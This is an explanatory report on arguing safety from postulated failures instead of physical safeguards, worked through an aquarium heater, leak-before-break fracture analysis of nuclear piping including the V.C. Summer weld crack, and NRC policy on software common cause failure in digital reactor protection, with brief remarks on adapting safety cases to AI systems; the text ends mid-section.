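# When failure analysis can replace a physical safeguard in the safety case for an AI system

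## What it means to argue safety from a postulated failure

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and military equipment, and researchers have begun to adapt them to AI systems. Engineers can address a possible failure by adding an architectural safeguard, which is a physical barrier or separate system built in to prevent or stop it. Or they can leave the design as it is, assume that the failure happens, and show by analysis that the harm stays within a limit fixed in advance. Engineers call the assumed failure a postulated failure. Postulated-failure analysis is the step-by-step account of how it spreads, what stops it and how much harm results.

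### One aquarium, argued twice

In a home aquarium, for example, an electric heater keeps the water at 25 °C in a room at 22 °C, and a thermostat switches the heater on and off. The fish can tolerate up to 30 °C. (These are round figures for illustration.) The owner worries that the thermostat will stick in the "on" position and the water will overheat.

She could buy a second thermostat, wire it in series with the one she has, and set it to cut the power at 28 °C. She could then argue that the water overheats only if both thermostats stick, which is very unlikely.

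Or she could buy nothing, suppose that the thermostat has already stuck, and work out how hot the water gets. The heater gives out 100 watts. The tank loses about 20 watts to the room for every degree by which the water is warmer than the air, so the water stops warming once the loss has caught up with the heater:

highest water temperature = room temperature + heater power ÷ heat loss per degree = 22 + 100 ÷ 20 = 27 °C

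That leaves three degrees to spare. The thermostat is no more reliable than it was, but she argues that its reliability does not matter for overheating.

This kind of reasoning has been part of American aviation guidance for decades. Under *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a Federal Aviation Administration circular, the designer assumes that any single element, component or connection fails during a flight, however improbable the failure, and the aircraft must still be able to fly on and land safely. The designer also assumes further failures on the same flight, unless their joint probability with the first is extremely small.

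### The terms

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024) uses a standard definition of a safety case that limits the claim to "a given application in a given environment". For example, the owner's calculation holds for this heater in a room at 22 °C but would not hold in a greenhouse.

A hazard is a potential for harm. The aquarium has at least two, hot water and mains electricity next to water. A failure mode is a distinct way in which a part can fail, described by what the part then does or does not do. A thermostat, for example, can stick on or stick off, with quite different consequences. What counts as a failure mode depends on which level of the system the analyst is examining. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a training text for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, illustrates this with a doorbell. For someone who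 looks at the whole bell, "does not ring when pressed" is a failure mode, and a switch that makes no contact is one of its causes. For whoever buys the switch, the missing contact is the failure mode, and corrosion might be its cause. The handbook also counts some events as faults even though nothing breaks, such as a drawbridge lifting at the wrong moment because its attendant gave the command then.

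Propagation is the spread of a failure from the part where it starts to other parts or to people. Containment is whatever stops propagation before the harm gets too large. In the aquarium that is the loss of heat through the glass and the water surface. (Nuclear engineers also use the word for the reactor building, which will always be "the containment building" here.)

The second thermostat is an example of redundancy, which means having more than one way to do the same job, so that any one of them is enough. Common cause failure, in which two or more parts fail from one shared cause, can defeat redundancy. The glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists design deficiencies, manufacturing deficiencies, maintenance errors and natural events among the possible causes. For example, two thermostats from the same bad batch may well stick in the same week. A diverse backup,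 such as a cut-out that works on a different principle, is less likely to fail from the same cause.

The last element is the harm limit, the consequence that the analysis must show the failure does not exceed, which here is 30 °C. In nuclear safety, the IAEA describes deterministic analysis as checking types of accident against established acceptance criteria, without regard to the probabilities of the different event sequences. The owner's calculation likewise checks a failure against a limit without estimating how often thermostats stick.

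### From the part forwards, from the harm backwards

Analysts have two basic ways of tracing failures. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. The analyst lists each part, each way it can fail, and what follows for the system. Three lines of it for the aquarium:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Sticks on | Water settles at 27 °C, within the limit |
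| Thermostat | Sticks off | Water cools to 22 °C |
| Heater tube | Glass cracks | Water may become live, with a danger to the owner |

The last line is awkward. The temperature sum has nothing to do with it, and a second thermostat would not help much either.

Splitting failures into modes can greatly change the estimated chance of system failure. Vesely and colleagues consider two amplifiers in parallel, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. If the system fails only when both amplifiers fail, and they fail independently, the chance is one in a million. But an amplifier that short-circuits causes the system to fail on its own. In the example, short circuits account for 5% of amplifier failures, and a group of 28 lesser modes accounts for another 5%. Vesely and colleagues treat those modes as equally serious because they lack better information. The chance that a single amplifier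 failure causes the system to fail is then two in ten thousand, 200 times the estimate that ignored failure modes.

A fault tree runs the other way. The analyst picks an unwanted event, puts it at the top, and works down through its immediate causes, joined by AND where all of them are necessary and by OR where any one will do:

- The heater drives the water past 30 °C if both of the following hold (AND).
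- The thermostat sticks on.
- The room is above 25 °C, or the heater is above 160 watts (OR).

The bottom line states two conditions that were only implicit in the owner's calculation. The second thermostat would add another item under the AND.

Starting from the harm can take much less work. Vesely and colleagues report that analysts of the Minuteman missile drew only three fault trees, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch, and in doing so examined the whole system. However, a fault tree includes only the faults that lead to the chosen top event and that the analyst finds credible, so it is not a complete list of causes.

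According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early risk calculation discouraged the agency from using quantitative analysis because it gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success. NASA relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the Challenger accident in 1986, then began to use fault trees more.

### Five premises

Neither technique includes a rule for when an analyst may stop and conclude that no harm results. That conclusion depends on five premises, which later sections refer to by the names given here.

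1. *Coverage.* The postulated failures cover all the failures that matter.
2. *Propagation.* The analyst has modelled correctly how the failure spreads.
3. *Independence.* Whatever stops the failure does not depend on the thing that failed, or share a cause of failure with it.
4. *Harm limit.* The limit is the right one, so that staying within it really does mean acceptable harm.
5. *Constancy.* The system stays as it was when the analyst studied it.

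Vesely and colleagues say that listing every failure mode is simply impossible for any system of real complexity. Some failure modes belong to no single part. One of the handbook's contributors had been a draftsman on minesweepers, where separate sections drew the hull, the wiring and the plumbing. The combined plans showed that a drain from the deck above would keep the gyro room door from opening properly. If the coverage premise can be met at all, it has to be met with bounding cases. *Glossary of terms* (2026), which the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wrote for a draft revision of its principles, defines a bounding case as a single situation more extreme, in all important respects, than any member of the class it represents. "Heater on at full power for ever" is a bounding case. It is worse for temperature than a thermostat that sticks for an hour or reads two degrees low, so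 the owner can leave those off her list. It does not bound the cracked tube, which is dangerous in a different respect.

The propagation premise depends on the figure of 20 watts per degree. If the true figure is 10, the water reaches 32 °C and the fish die, however careful the rest of the reasoning is. Vesely and colleagues point out that a decision based on a grossly wrong model will be grossly wrong too. The owner can check her figure by leaving the heater running for a couple of days before she buys any fish, but few engineers can run the real accident in advance.

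Independence between failures is easy to overlook when there is no obvious backup. Suppose that an air conditioner keeps the room at 22 °C in summer, and that one power surge both welds the thermostat shut and disables the air conditioner. The room warms to 28 °C and the water to 33 °C. The owner's containment depended on the air conditioner, though she never thought of it as a safeguard. A failure can also change the conditions under which everything else has to work. For example, a tank built for a certain pressure proves little if the postulated failure produces a higher one. Vesely and colleagues treat a four-engined aircraft with one dead engine as a new system with different landing characteristics, and point out that losing two engines gives six different systems, depending on which two fail. In a fault tree, the analyst should therefore ask how likely the next part is to fail *given*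 that the first has failed, which may be much more likely than the same failure under normal conditions.

The harm limit is partly fact and partly a decision. Thirty degrees may be wrong for this species. Temperature may also be the wrong quantity to limit, since warm water holds less oxygen, which may harm the fish before the heat itself kills them. Such an error is hard to catch within the analysis because every later step assumes the limit is correct.

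The argument holds only while the design stays constant. A year later, the owner replaces the heater with a 200-watt model from the same shop. Nothing has failed, but the argument is no longer valid because the calculated temperature is now 32 °C. Vesely and colleagues hold that a changed design needs its own analysis. The Ministry of Defence procedure likewise updates the safety case throughout the project, with new reports before trials, production and entry into service, and data from operation afterwards. Where a system goes into use with restrictions, ASEMS has the responsible official consider how to tell the people who need to know and how to enforce compliance. For the aquarium, the restriction would be "no heater above 160 watts", which the owner has probably not written down.

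All five have to hold. If any one is false, the fish may still survive, but the analysis no longer gives us reason to expect that it will.

### What hangs on the choice

A safeguard costs money to buy and install, and it needs inspection for as long as the system runs. Adding one doesn't spare the owner all analysis either, because under the rule about changed designs, the aquarium with two thermostats is a new system and needs its own analysis. The added parts can also fail. If the second thermostat cuts the power when it should not, the fish get cold. Vesely and colleagues joke about a safety coordinator who adds so many safety devices that the reliability staff can hardly get the system to work. They also calculate the effect of upkeep on a system that has a one-in-a-million chance of hardware failure in a month and is shut down for a five-minute check every month. The check alone makes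 the system unavailable about one ten-thousandth of the time, roughly a hundred times the contribution of the hardware.

Redundancy can also lead the analyst to underestimate the risk. Suppose that failures inside the chosen boundary of the system have a probability of one in a thousand, and those outside it one in ten thousand. Duplicating the parts reduces the calculated probability of an inside failure to one in a million, but the probability of an outside failure stays the same. The system will therefore fail about a hundred times more often than the analyst believes, almost always because of something outside the boundary.

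However, a physical safeguard needs less foresight than the analysis does. A cut-out at 28 °C responds to the temperature of the water, whatever the cause, so it works against a stuck thermostat and also against the 200-watt heater that nobody had thought about when they fitted the cut-out. Where foresight is poor, this advantage may justify the safeguard.

Analysis also saves less than it first appears to. The owner who bought nothing still relies on physical features that were already there: the glass, the open water surface, the modest heater and the cool room. Similarly, in nuclear safety, ONR defines "unmitigated consequences" as those that follow when all safety measures are absent or fail, but lets analysts count passive features such as walls and pipes unless the fault affects them. This is reasonable, since a wall can remain intact when a pump stops. But because people are more likely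 to drill through a wall than to disconnect something labelled as a safety device, a wall that supports a safety argument needs the protection a safeguard would get.

The aquarium heater has a handful of failure modes, and its owner decides when to change it. An analyst can't count on a short list of failures or control over changes with a modern AI system. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on clear system boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes. Developers of generative AI, by contrast, discover much of what a model can do only after training it, and an outside supplier may update the model without the system owner having any control over the change. Burton (2022) notes in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that for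 all but the most trivial uses of machine learning, it is not feasible to specify the correct output for every input, so it can be unclear what would count as a failure. The analyst therefore has to postulate failures of a part that may soon change, when nobody can list the ways it fails.

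## Nuclear piping: fracture analysis in place of barriers against pipe breaks

Steel pipes change slowly and fail in a small number of well-studied ways. Owners of American nuclear reactors have relied on this to justify removing safeguards against broken pipes or never installing them. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type in the United States, pumps circulate hot, high-pressure water between the reactor vessel and the steam generators. If one of the large pipes in this loop snapped, the reactor would lose its coolant. The escaping jet would also hit nearby equipment and make the broken pipe ends whip around. Engineers call these the dynamic effects of the break.

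### Why the restraints came out

General Design Criterion 4 in *10 CFR 50 App A* requires nuclear plants to protect important equipment against flying debris, whipping pipes and discharging fluid. *Summary and Issue Identification, CRGR Agenda Item, Meeting No. 119* (Conran, 1987) recounts that for more than fifteen years the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took this to require hardware. Designers assumed that a pipe would break completely and its two ends would separate, so they added steel restraints to catch the pipe and shields to stop the jet. In a memo headed *Catawba Nuclear Station* (1983), an engineer estimated the radiation dose to workers due to 20 restraints on the main loop and 140 elsewhere in the plant.

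To inspect the pipes, workers had to remove the restraints and reinstall them while working in a radioactive area. A restraint reinstalled out of alignment could stress the pipe and make a break more likely. In 1984 the NRC invited plant owners to apply for exemptions if they could show that these drawbacks outweighed the protection the restraints provided.

The NRC then amended the rule twice, according to its *Issue 119 Piping Review Committee Recommendations*. The April 1986 amendment covered the main loops of pressurised water reactors, and the October 1987 amendment extended the change to all high-energy piping, meaning pipes that carry hot or high-pressure fluid. Owners may now leave dynamic effects out of the design basis, the set of conditions that a plant must withstand, if approved analyses show that "the probability of fluid system piping rupture is extremely low".

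The NRC staff expected the change to save $186 million across 85 pressurised water reactors, or about $2 million each, and about $100 million for each new unit. The staff did not quantify the risk to the public, but they judged any increase insignificant and thought safety would improve on balance. Conran noted that the NRC's internal review committee had earlier doubted whether the cost study was adequate support for such a broad rule. The detailed study had looked only at the main loops and, in boiling water reactors, the recirculation pipes. The commission's advisory committee on reactor safeguards, ACRS (1987), nevertheless endorsed the amendment.

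### The analysis

The analysis that satisfies the rule is called leak-before-break. It aims to show that a cracked pipe will leak enough for operators to notice long before the crack can break the pipe. The analyst therefore postulates a smaller failure than the full break, a crack right through the wall, and shows that it will not grow into a full break unnoticed. The NRC's *Leak-Before-Break Evaluation Procedures* (2007), section 3.6.3 of the manual for its reviewers, gives an acceptable procedure:

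1. Find the places where the loads and the material properties combine least favourably.
2. Postulate a through-wall crack there, large enough to leak ten times as much in normal operation as the detectors can sense.
3. Calculate the critical crack, the size at which the pipe would break under normal loads plus the largest earthquake in the design basis. It must be at least twice the size of the postulated crack.
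4. Multiply those loads by 1.4 and show that the postulated crack still does not run. The factor falls to 1.0 if the analyst adds the loads as absolute values, so that none can cancel another.

The factor of ten allows for particles clogging a crack and for leak predictions, instruments and people being somewhat unreliable. An applicant can use a smaller factor only with a detailed justification.

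Suppose that a plant can detect a leak of 1 gallon (3.8 litres) a minute. The analyst must then postulate a crack that leaks 10 gallons a minute. Take a stainless-steel pipe with an inside diameter of 29 inches and a wall 2.5 inches thick, and suppose that the leak calculation gives a crack 6 inches long, running round the pipe. For this kind of steel, the NRC accepts a fairly simple formula for the bending stress at which the remaining metal gives way:

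bending stress at collapse = (2σ ÷ π) × (2 sin β − sin θ), where β = ½ × (π − θ − πP ÷ σ)

θ is half the angle that the crack covers, in radians, and P is the stress pulling the pipe lengthwise, mostly from the water pressure. The flow stress, σ, is roughly the stress at which the steel keeps stretching without bearing more load. The NRC's default for σ at moderate loads is 51,000 pounds per square inch (psi). For illustration, if P is 7,000 psi and the bending stress in the earthquake is 15,000 psi, the pipe collapses when θ reaches 1.18, which is a crack 37 inches long in a circumference of 99 inches. With the factor of 1.4, the bending stress is 21,000 psi and the pipe collapses when the crack is 32 inches long.

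| Check | Longest crack the pipe can bear | Crack it has to bear |
|---|---|---|
| Crack size (factor of 2) | 37 inches | 12 inches |
| Load (factor of 1.4) | 32 inches | 6 inches |

This pipe passes easily, but a narrow one might not, because a 6-inch crack would run about a third of the way around a pipe 6 inches across. Scott, Olson and Wilkowski (2002) note in *Development of Technical Basis for Leak-Before-Break Evaluation Procedures* that the NRC first accepted the method in the mid-1980s for large, high-quality pipes.

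None of these steps produces a probability, although the rule requires the probability of rupture to be extremely low. According to Conran, the staff's guidance was about one rupture in a million reactor-years. For the 123 reactors in the staff's cost estimates, that is one rupture in roughly 8,000 years, which operating experience could never confirm. The 2007 procedures let reviewers assume that a pipe with sufficient margins, sound fabrication and adequate inspection meets the criterion. Conran's 1987 memo recorded a request to remove the word "assume" from that sentence, but the 2007 version still contains it.

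### Which pipes qualify, and what stayed

The calculation starts from a crack that leaks, so it is of little use for a pipe that could break without leaking first. The NRC procedures therefore have reviewers check for specific causes of failure before they accept any calculation. Water hammer, a sudden surge in the flow, can load a pipe far beyond what the analyst assumed. Erosion can thin a wide area of the wall, which may then burst all at once. Conran raised wall thinning together with the pipe rupture at the Surry plant, which the NRC was still assessing. Corrosion and fatigue can start cracks in many places and lengthen them. A brittle pipe can break from a crack that a tough one would survive. Reviewers also look for creep, the slow stretching of hot metal, and for outside causes such as a failed support or equipment striking the pipe.

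The method normally applies only to pipes in the two highest quality classes of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code. An owner must apply it to a whole piping system or to a stretch that can be analysed by itself, typically between two anchor points, and not just to a single favourable weld. Pipes outside the containment building qualify only if leak detection there is as good as it is inside.

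The concession covers dynamic effects only. Owners must still design the emergency cooling and the containment building for a full break. They must also show that electrical and mechanical equipment would work in the conditions that follow one, though the NRC allows some exceptions. If the fracture analysis is wrong, the plant still has ways to cool the fuel and hold in the radioactivity. But this backup is weaker without the restraints and shields, which were there partly to keep a broken pipe from wrecking the safety systems. Without them, a break could damage the equipment that has to deal with it. The regulations may change soon. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal to rewrite much of the NRC's licensing framework.

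### The crack at V.C. Summer

On 7 October 2000, at the start of a refuelling shutdown, staff at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina found boric acid crystals on the floor of the containment building and around one of the main pipes. The crystals weighed more than 200 pounds, according to the NRC's *Reactor Coolant System Weld Issues*. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, which stays behind when leaked water evaporates. The NRC's *Morning Report for October 13, 2000* (2000) shows that the pipe had the same dimensions as the one in the example above.

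The water had come through a crack 2.5 inches long in the weld between the pipe and the reactor vessel. The cause was primary water stress corrosion cracking, in which reactor water slowly cracks a susceptible metal that is under tension. The NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* (2001) attributes the high tension in this weld to repeated repairs in 1978. Leak-before-break approvals rested on the assumption that no such mechanism was at work. The NRC later acknowledged that its procedures did not allow for active degradation of this kind, and that such degradation was occurring in systems with these approvals.

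Inspections in 1987 and 1993 had met the code and found no unacceptable flaw. During the shutdown, the plant's contractors tested the weld with ultrasound, then cut it out and examined it in a laboratory. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report* (2001) describes a second flaw that the ultrasonic test had missed, 0.615 inches deep, or about a quarter of the wall. The crack had leaked for several months, but leak detection had not caught it. The plant had been losing about 0.3 gallons a minute from unidentified sources, well under the limit of 1, and the first warning came from crystals on the floor. Missing this leak doesn't contradict the leak-before-break calculation, which relies on operators noticing a leak of 10 gallons a minute.

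The coverage premise failed because reviewers had not ruled out every mechanism that could crack the pipe. The pipe held anyway, partly because of the analysis itself. The analyst assumes a through-wall crack, whatever its cause, so the stability calculation is as valid for a corrosion crack as for any other, provided that the crack comes through the wall and leaks while it is still short.

The direction of the crack also helped. It ran along the pipe, and the NRC staff calculated that the tolerable length of such a crack becomes about ten times greater once it has come through the wall. The tolerable length of a crack running round the pipe does not increase in this way, and such a crack can sever the pipe. Testing had found signs of short cracks running round the pipe, 0.5 and 0.6 inches long, in the welds of the other two hot pipes. If corrosion spreads round the inside of a pipe before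 it comes through anywhere, the pipe might break without leaking first, and then the propagation premise fails too. The Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, concluded in *Application of xLPR to Small Diameter Piping Nozzles* that this kind of break could not simply be dismissed for small-diameter welds.

### Adding the missing mechanism

The owner replaced the weld with a more resistant alloy. It also planned a daily check of the water balance and an alarm for a leak of 0.75 gallons a minute, according to the NRC's *Information Notice 2000-17, Supplement 2* (2001). In that notice, the NRC listed whether leak-before-break still applied as one of the questions to resolve.

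The other two hot pipes still had their small flaws. The owner wanted to run the plant for two fuel cycles, about three years, before dealing with them. Its crack growth formula, based on 17 specimens from three welds, predicted that the worst flaw would reach the permitted depth in 3.2 years. The NRC staff thought this was too little data for a best estimate. They raised the growth rate by half to cover every specimen, which by simple proportion cuts 3.2 years to about 2.1, and allowed the plant to run for one cycle.

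In its 2007 procedures the NRC recommended against using the susceptible weld alloys in new pressurised water reactors, but owners of existing plants could not easily replace every weld. The NRC and EPRI developed a computer program, xLPR ("extremely low probability of rupture"), that can account for stress corrosion. Programs of this type simulate the life of a weld many times, with different values for uncertain quantities such as crack growth and stress, and count how often the pipe breaks before anyone finds a leak. Analysts can use these results to estimate the probability of a break, which reviewers had been allowed to assume since the 1980s.

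In *Probabilistic Leak-Before-Break Evaluation*, Sallaberry, Kurth and colleagues (2021) applied xLPR to one common design, the Westinghouse plant with four coolant loops. An NRC follow-up study covered a wider range of designs. In a summary of the results, the NRC reported that all the piping systems evaluated still met General Design Criterion 4, even with stress corrosion. These systems included the vessel outlet welds of three-loop plants, the type that cracked at V.C. Summer. When the analysts assumed that operators would detect a leak of 1 gallon a minute, no simulated pipe ruptured.

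This is fairly strong support for the original approvals, though it came some twenty years after the crack. It also depends on the accuracy of the inputs. In its work on small pipes, EPRI found that the assumed stresses left over from welding strongly affected the probability of rupture. And xLPR cannot account for a mechanism that nobody has put into it. The NRC says it can model stress corrosion and thermal fatigue, and has used it to assess what stress corrosion findings in French reactors mean for American ones. The role of xLPR is still growing. In a 2026 document, the NRC described a licensing strategy that combines the old approvals with xLPR results to argue that a pipe rupture causing a loss-of-coolant accident is extremely unlikely.

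The engineers could repair the argument because few mechanisms threaten a steel pipe. Reviewers can check each piping system for the known ones, and when stress corrosion turned out to be missing from the analysis, researchers had one mechanism to add. They could keep much of the old analysis because the physics was well understood. The strength of a cracked pipe depends on its dimensions, loads and material, which engineers can measure or bound. Above all, operators had early warning, because cracks like the one at V.C. Summer usually take years to grow and then leak. EPRI's *xLPR Estimation of PWR Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies* later estimated how long operators would have between a detectable leak and a loss-of-coolant accident. At V.C. Summer, the operators missed the leak for months and still had time to cut out the weld.

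## Digital reactor protection: showing that a plant survives a software failure

Owners of American nuclear plants are starting to replace analogue protection systems with digital ones, and they have to show that the plant would survive a software error. Unlike a cracked pipe, which usually leaks for a long time before it breaks, a software error may have no effect for years, until the plant reaches a condition that nobody tested and the program suddenly does the wrong thing.

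A protection system monitors quantities such as pressure and temperature. When one of them goes out of range, the system shuts the reactor down or starts the emergency cooling. For reliability, designers give it several redundant channels. Suppose that there are four, that any two are enough to shut the reactor down, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing when needed. (These are round figures for illustration.) If the channels fail independently, the system fails only when at least three of them do:

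chance of system failure ≈ 4 × (1 ÷ 1,000)³ = 4 in a billion

Now suppose that one channel failure in a hundred comes from a defect that all four channels share. The chance of losing the whole system becomes 2,500 times higher, at about 1 in 100,000, and a fifth channel of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

Channels that run the same software share all its defects. *Common-Cause Failure Mitigation Practices and Knowledge Gaps* (Wood, Pullum and colleagues, 2012) includes the destruction of Ariane 5 flight 501 among its examples of common cause failure. The rocket had two inertial reference units, one as a backup for the other. Both ran the same program, and the same calculation overflowed in both.

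Owners want digital systems anyway because analogue equipment has problems too. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, list drifting signals, high maintenance costs and a lack of suppliers. They describe common cause failure of software as an obstacle to qualifying the digital replacements.

The figure of one in a hundred was invented, and nobody has a reliable figure to replace it. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (revision 9, 2024), the guidance NRC staff use to review digital upgrades, states that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are, but that engineers can analyse their effects. The applicant therefore assumes that the software has failed and works out what happens to the plant, much as the aquarium owner did with her thermostat.

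### How the policy developed

American regulators worried about shared failures before plants had digital protection. The NRC traces its concern to 1969, when its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for such failures. The general design criteria of 1971 required designers to consider "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" but did not yet set specific requirements for them. In NUREG-0493 (1979), the NRC staff assessed how well a computer-based protection system that Westinghouse had proposed would withstand these failures.

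The Commission that heads the agency adopted a policy for digital systems in 1993. *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2021), from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, reproduces its terms. An applicant had to assume that each common-mode failure occurred during each event in the plant's accident analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the applicant had to provide a diverse backup, which could do the same job or a different one.

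NUREG/CR-6303, a report of December 1994, gave analysts a method for postulating common-mode failures in the protection system and finding which parts of the design need more protection. The method divides the system into blocks, as reviewers still do today. A block is a set of equipment and software whose internal failures analysts can credibly assume will not spread outside it. It can be a whole computer or a single subroutine. If four channels and the emergency cooling all use the same voting subroutine, the analyst has to assume that it fails in all of them together. The analyst assumes that blocks diverse from the failed one work normally.

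This makes the analysis manageable, but it also makes the independence premise depend on where the analyst draws the boundaries between blocks. If two supposedly diverse blocks contain the same piece of bought-in code, the analysis includes a backup that the plant does not have. Diversity is also difficult to measure. A later report, NUREG/CR-7007, offers a method for calculating how diverse a system is, but the NRC warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that it should not be the sole basis for a claim.

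### What the failed software might do

The analyst has to consider two effects of a software failure. The software may not act when the plant needs it, so the reactor keeps running or the cooling does not start. Or it may act when nothing is wrong (spurious operation), for example by opening a valve during normal operation.

The analyst combines a loss of function with each upset or accident in the plant's safety analysis, but treats a spurious action as the start of an event, with no other accident going on. This assumption reduces the number of cases but is somewhat optimistic. The NRC acknowledges that a spurious action may occur only when a particular set of signals is present, and an accident is a likely source of unusual signals.

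A partial response can be worse than total failure if the displays are also wrong, so an analysis that considers only total failure can miss the worst case. Suppose emergency cooling requires a pump to start and a valve to open. The operators have 20 minutes to get water to the core, and doing it by hand takes them 8.

| | Nothing starts, and the display shows it | Pump starts, valve stays shut, display shows normal flow |
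|---|---|---|
| Operators realise that cooling has failed | after 1 minute | after 15 minutes |
| Water reaches the core | after 9 minutes | after 23 minutes |

In the second case more of the equipment works, but the operators have good reason to believe that the cooling is running. They discover the problem only when other readings, such as the water level, fail to recover, and must then decide which instruments to trust. The times are invented, but the NRC makes the same point about a partial start of the emergency cooling that falsely indicates success. It has reviewers consider both partial and total failure, together with false indications.

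Total failure is therefore not a bounding case, because it disables more equipment than a partial failure but takes less time to diagnose. The alternative is to analyse partial failures. With ten pumps and valves, each of which may or may not respond and may have a correct or a false indicator, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. Analysts have to use judgement to pick out the bad ones. However, they are choosing among the things that the protection system can do to the plant, so they do not need a list of the defects in its code, which nobody could write.

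### Ruling the failure out

How much analysis the NRC expects depends on what the system does. The reactor trip system, which shuts the reactor down, needs a detailed assessment. A chiller for the control room needs much less, because the staff have other ways to control the temperature and can shut the plant down if they have to. But if the chiller shares a network with a more important system, the owner has to assess the chiller using the methods for that system.

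The owner may first try to show that a common cause failure needs no further consideration. One way is to build diversity into the digital system, for example by running one program in two of the channels and a different program in the other two. Each diverse portion must be able to perform the safety function alone. The portions may not share power supplies, memory, communications modules or maintenance tools whose failure could disable that function. This diversity is itself an architectural safeguard, so choosing it does not save the owner much.

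Testing needs no extra hardware, but the NRC sets a very demanding criterion for it. The tests must cover:

- every possible combination of inputs and every possible sequence of inputs, including analogue values above and below the normal range;
- every path that the program can take through its logic;
- every transition between modes of operation.

The testers must check every output against an answer fixed in advance, using a system that accurately represents the one to be installed. They may leave out unused inputs if the system can force them into a safe state.

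Having to test sequences of inputs makes this very hard. A device with 20 on/off inputs has 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, which take about 17 minutes to test at a thousand tests a second. But any combination can follow any other, which gives about a trillion pairs, and testing those would take 35 years. Sequences of three would take more than 36 million years. A very simple device might pass, but the NRC accepts that most digital systems cannot be fully tested.

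An owner can also propose and justify another technique. The NRC's example is a watchdog timer, a circuit that does not depend on the system's software and puts the equipment into its safe state when the software stops responding. The industry had asked for this example, according to the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*. A watchdog works well when a program hangs but does not detect a program that keeps running and gives the wrong answer, which is why the NRC says only that a watchdog may address certain vulnerabilities.

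For less important systems, but not for a reactor trip system, reviewers will accept a qualitative argument that failure is unlikely, based on the design, the quality of the development work and operating experience.

### Living with the failure

If the owner cannot rule out the failure, another system in the plant may be able to do the job. Many reactors already have a separate system that shuts them down if the normal one fails to. The owner may count it as a diverse backup, even if it is not safety-grade, provided that it is not vulnerable to the same defect, responds to the same events, and is good enough to work in the conditions at the time. But if the owner later moves it to the same digital platform as the main system, it may no longer count as a backup, because one defect could disable both.

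Operators can also serve as the backup. The NRC sets these conditions:

- An evaluation of human factors must show that the action is feasible and reliable and that people can complete it in time.
- The controls and displays must be unlikely to fail from the same cause as the digital system. The manual controls should, for example, connect downstream of any equipment that the failure could affect.
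- The operators must be able to reach the equipment during the event, and it must work in those conditions.
- The controls and displays must be good enough to keep the plant within its operating limits.

In the cooling example, a crew that practises only the total failure has 11 minutes to spare in that case but is three minutes late in the partial failure. A sound evaluation would have to include the misleading display, or the crew would need an independent display that shows the true flow.

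Finally, the owner may do nothing and show that the consequences are acceptable. This is postulated-failure analysis in its purest form, and the NRC's harm limits for it are as follows:

| Postulated event | The plant must stay within these limits |
|---|---|
| Software failure during an upset that engineers expect in the plant's lifetime | Radiation release no more than 10% of the dose guideline; reactor coolant boundary intact |
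| Software failure during a postulated accident | Radiation release no more than the dose guideline; reactor coolant boundary and containment building intact |
| Spurious operation by itself | Consequences within the limits already in the plant's safety analysis or licence application |

The NRC's siting rules set a dose guideline of 25 rem (250 millisieverts) for a person who spends two hours at the site boundary. The limit for expected upsets is a tenth of that, 2.5 rem, because they happen more often.

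The analyst may use realistic values for the plant's power, temperatures and available equipment, whereas the leak-before-break procedure requires wide margins. The NRC is more lenient with digital systems because it classes their common cause failures as beyond the design basis, a category for accidents it considers too unlikely to need full treatment in the design. This is hard to reconcile with its view that nobody can predict how likely these failures are. The realistic assumptions may well be reasonable, since combining many pessimistic ones can make an analysis useless. But they depend on a judgement that the failure is rare, and postulating the failure was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

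The NRC also lets reviewers consider justifications for leaving a known vulnerability uncorrected. For example, an owner might use a leak-before-break argument to show that the plant does not need the digital system to handle a sudden pipe break. If this argument is sound, the owner has used one failure analysis to support another. But if the leak readings reach the operators through the new digital system, a single defect could both hide the leak and disable the response to the break.

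### What the Commission changed in May 2023

Under the 1993 policy, applicants usually provided a diverse backup for a safety function that a software failure could disable. In August 2022 the NRC's executive director for operations asked the Commission to relax this policy. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022) proposed letting applicants use risk estimates to justify their choice of defences, including "not providing any diverse automatic actuation of safety functions".

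The Commission approved the change, with edits, in May 2023. An owner may now omit the diverse automatic backup if the assessment shows that other measures adequately prevent or mitigate the failure, or that the failure is not risk significant. Otherwise, the owner must provide a diverse backup, either automatic or manual. The Commission also kept a separate requirement for independent and diverse displays and manual controls in the main control room. Operators use these for the most important functions, such as controlling the nuclear reaction and removing heat from the core. An owner may propose a different approach to this requirement too, if the plant is as safe without these displays and controls.

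To find out whether a failure is risk significant, the analyst uses a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the chances of many different accident sequences. The simplest method is to run it twice, once with the software failure impossible (a probability of 0) and once with it certain (a probability of 1). The failure is not risk significant if the difference is below both of these thresholds:

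- for damage to the reactor core, one in a million per year;
- for a large early release of radioactivity, one in ten million per year.

For a single safety function, the first calculation comes down to roughly this:

increase in core damage per year ≈ times per year that the plant needs the function × chance that every other defence fails

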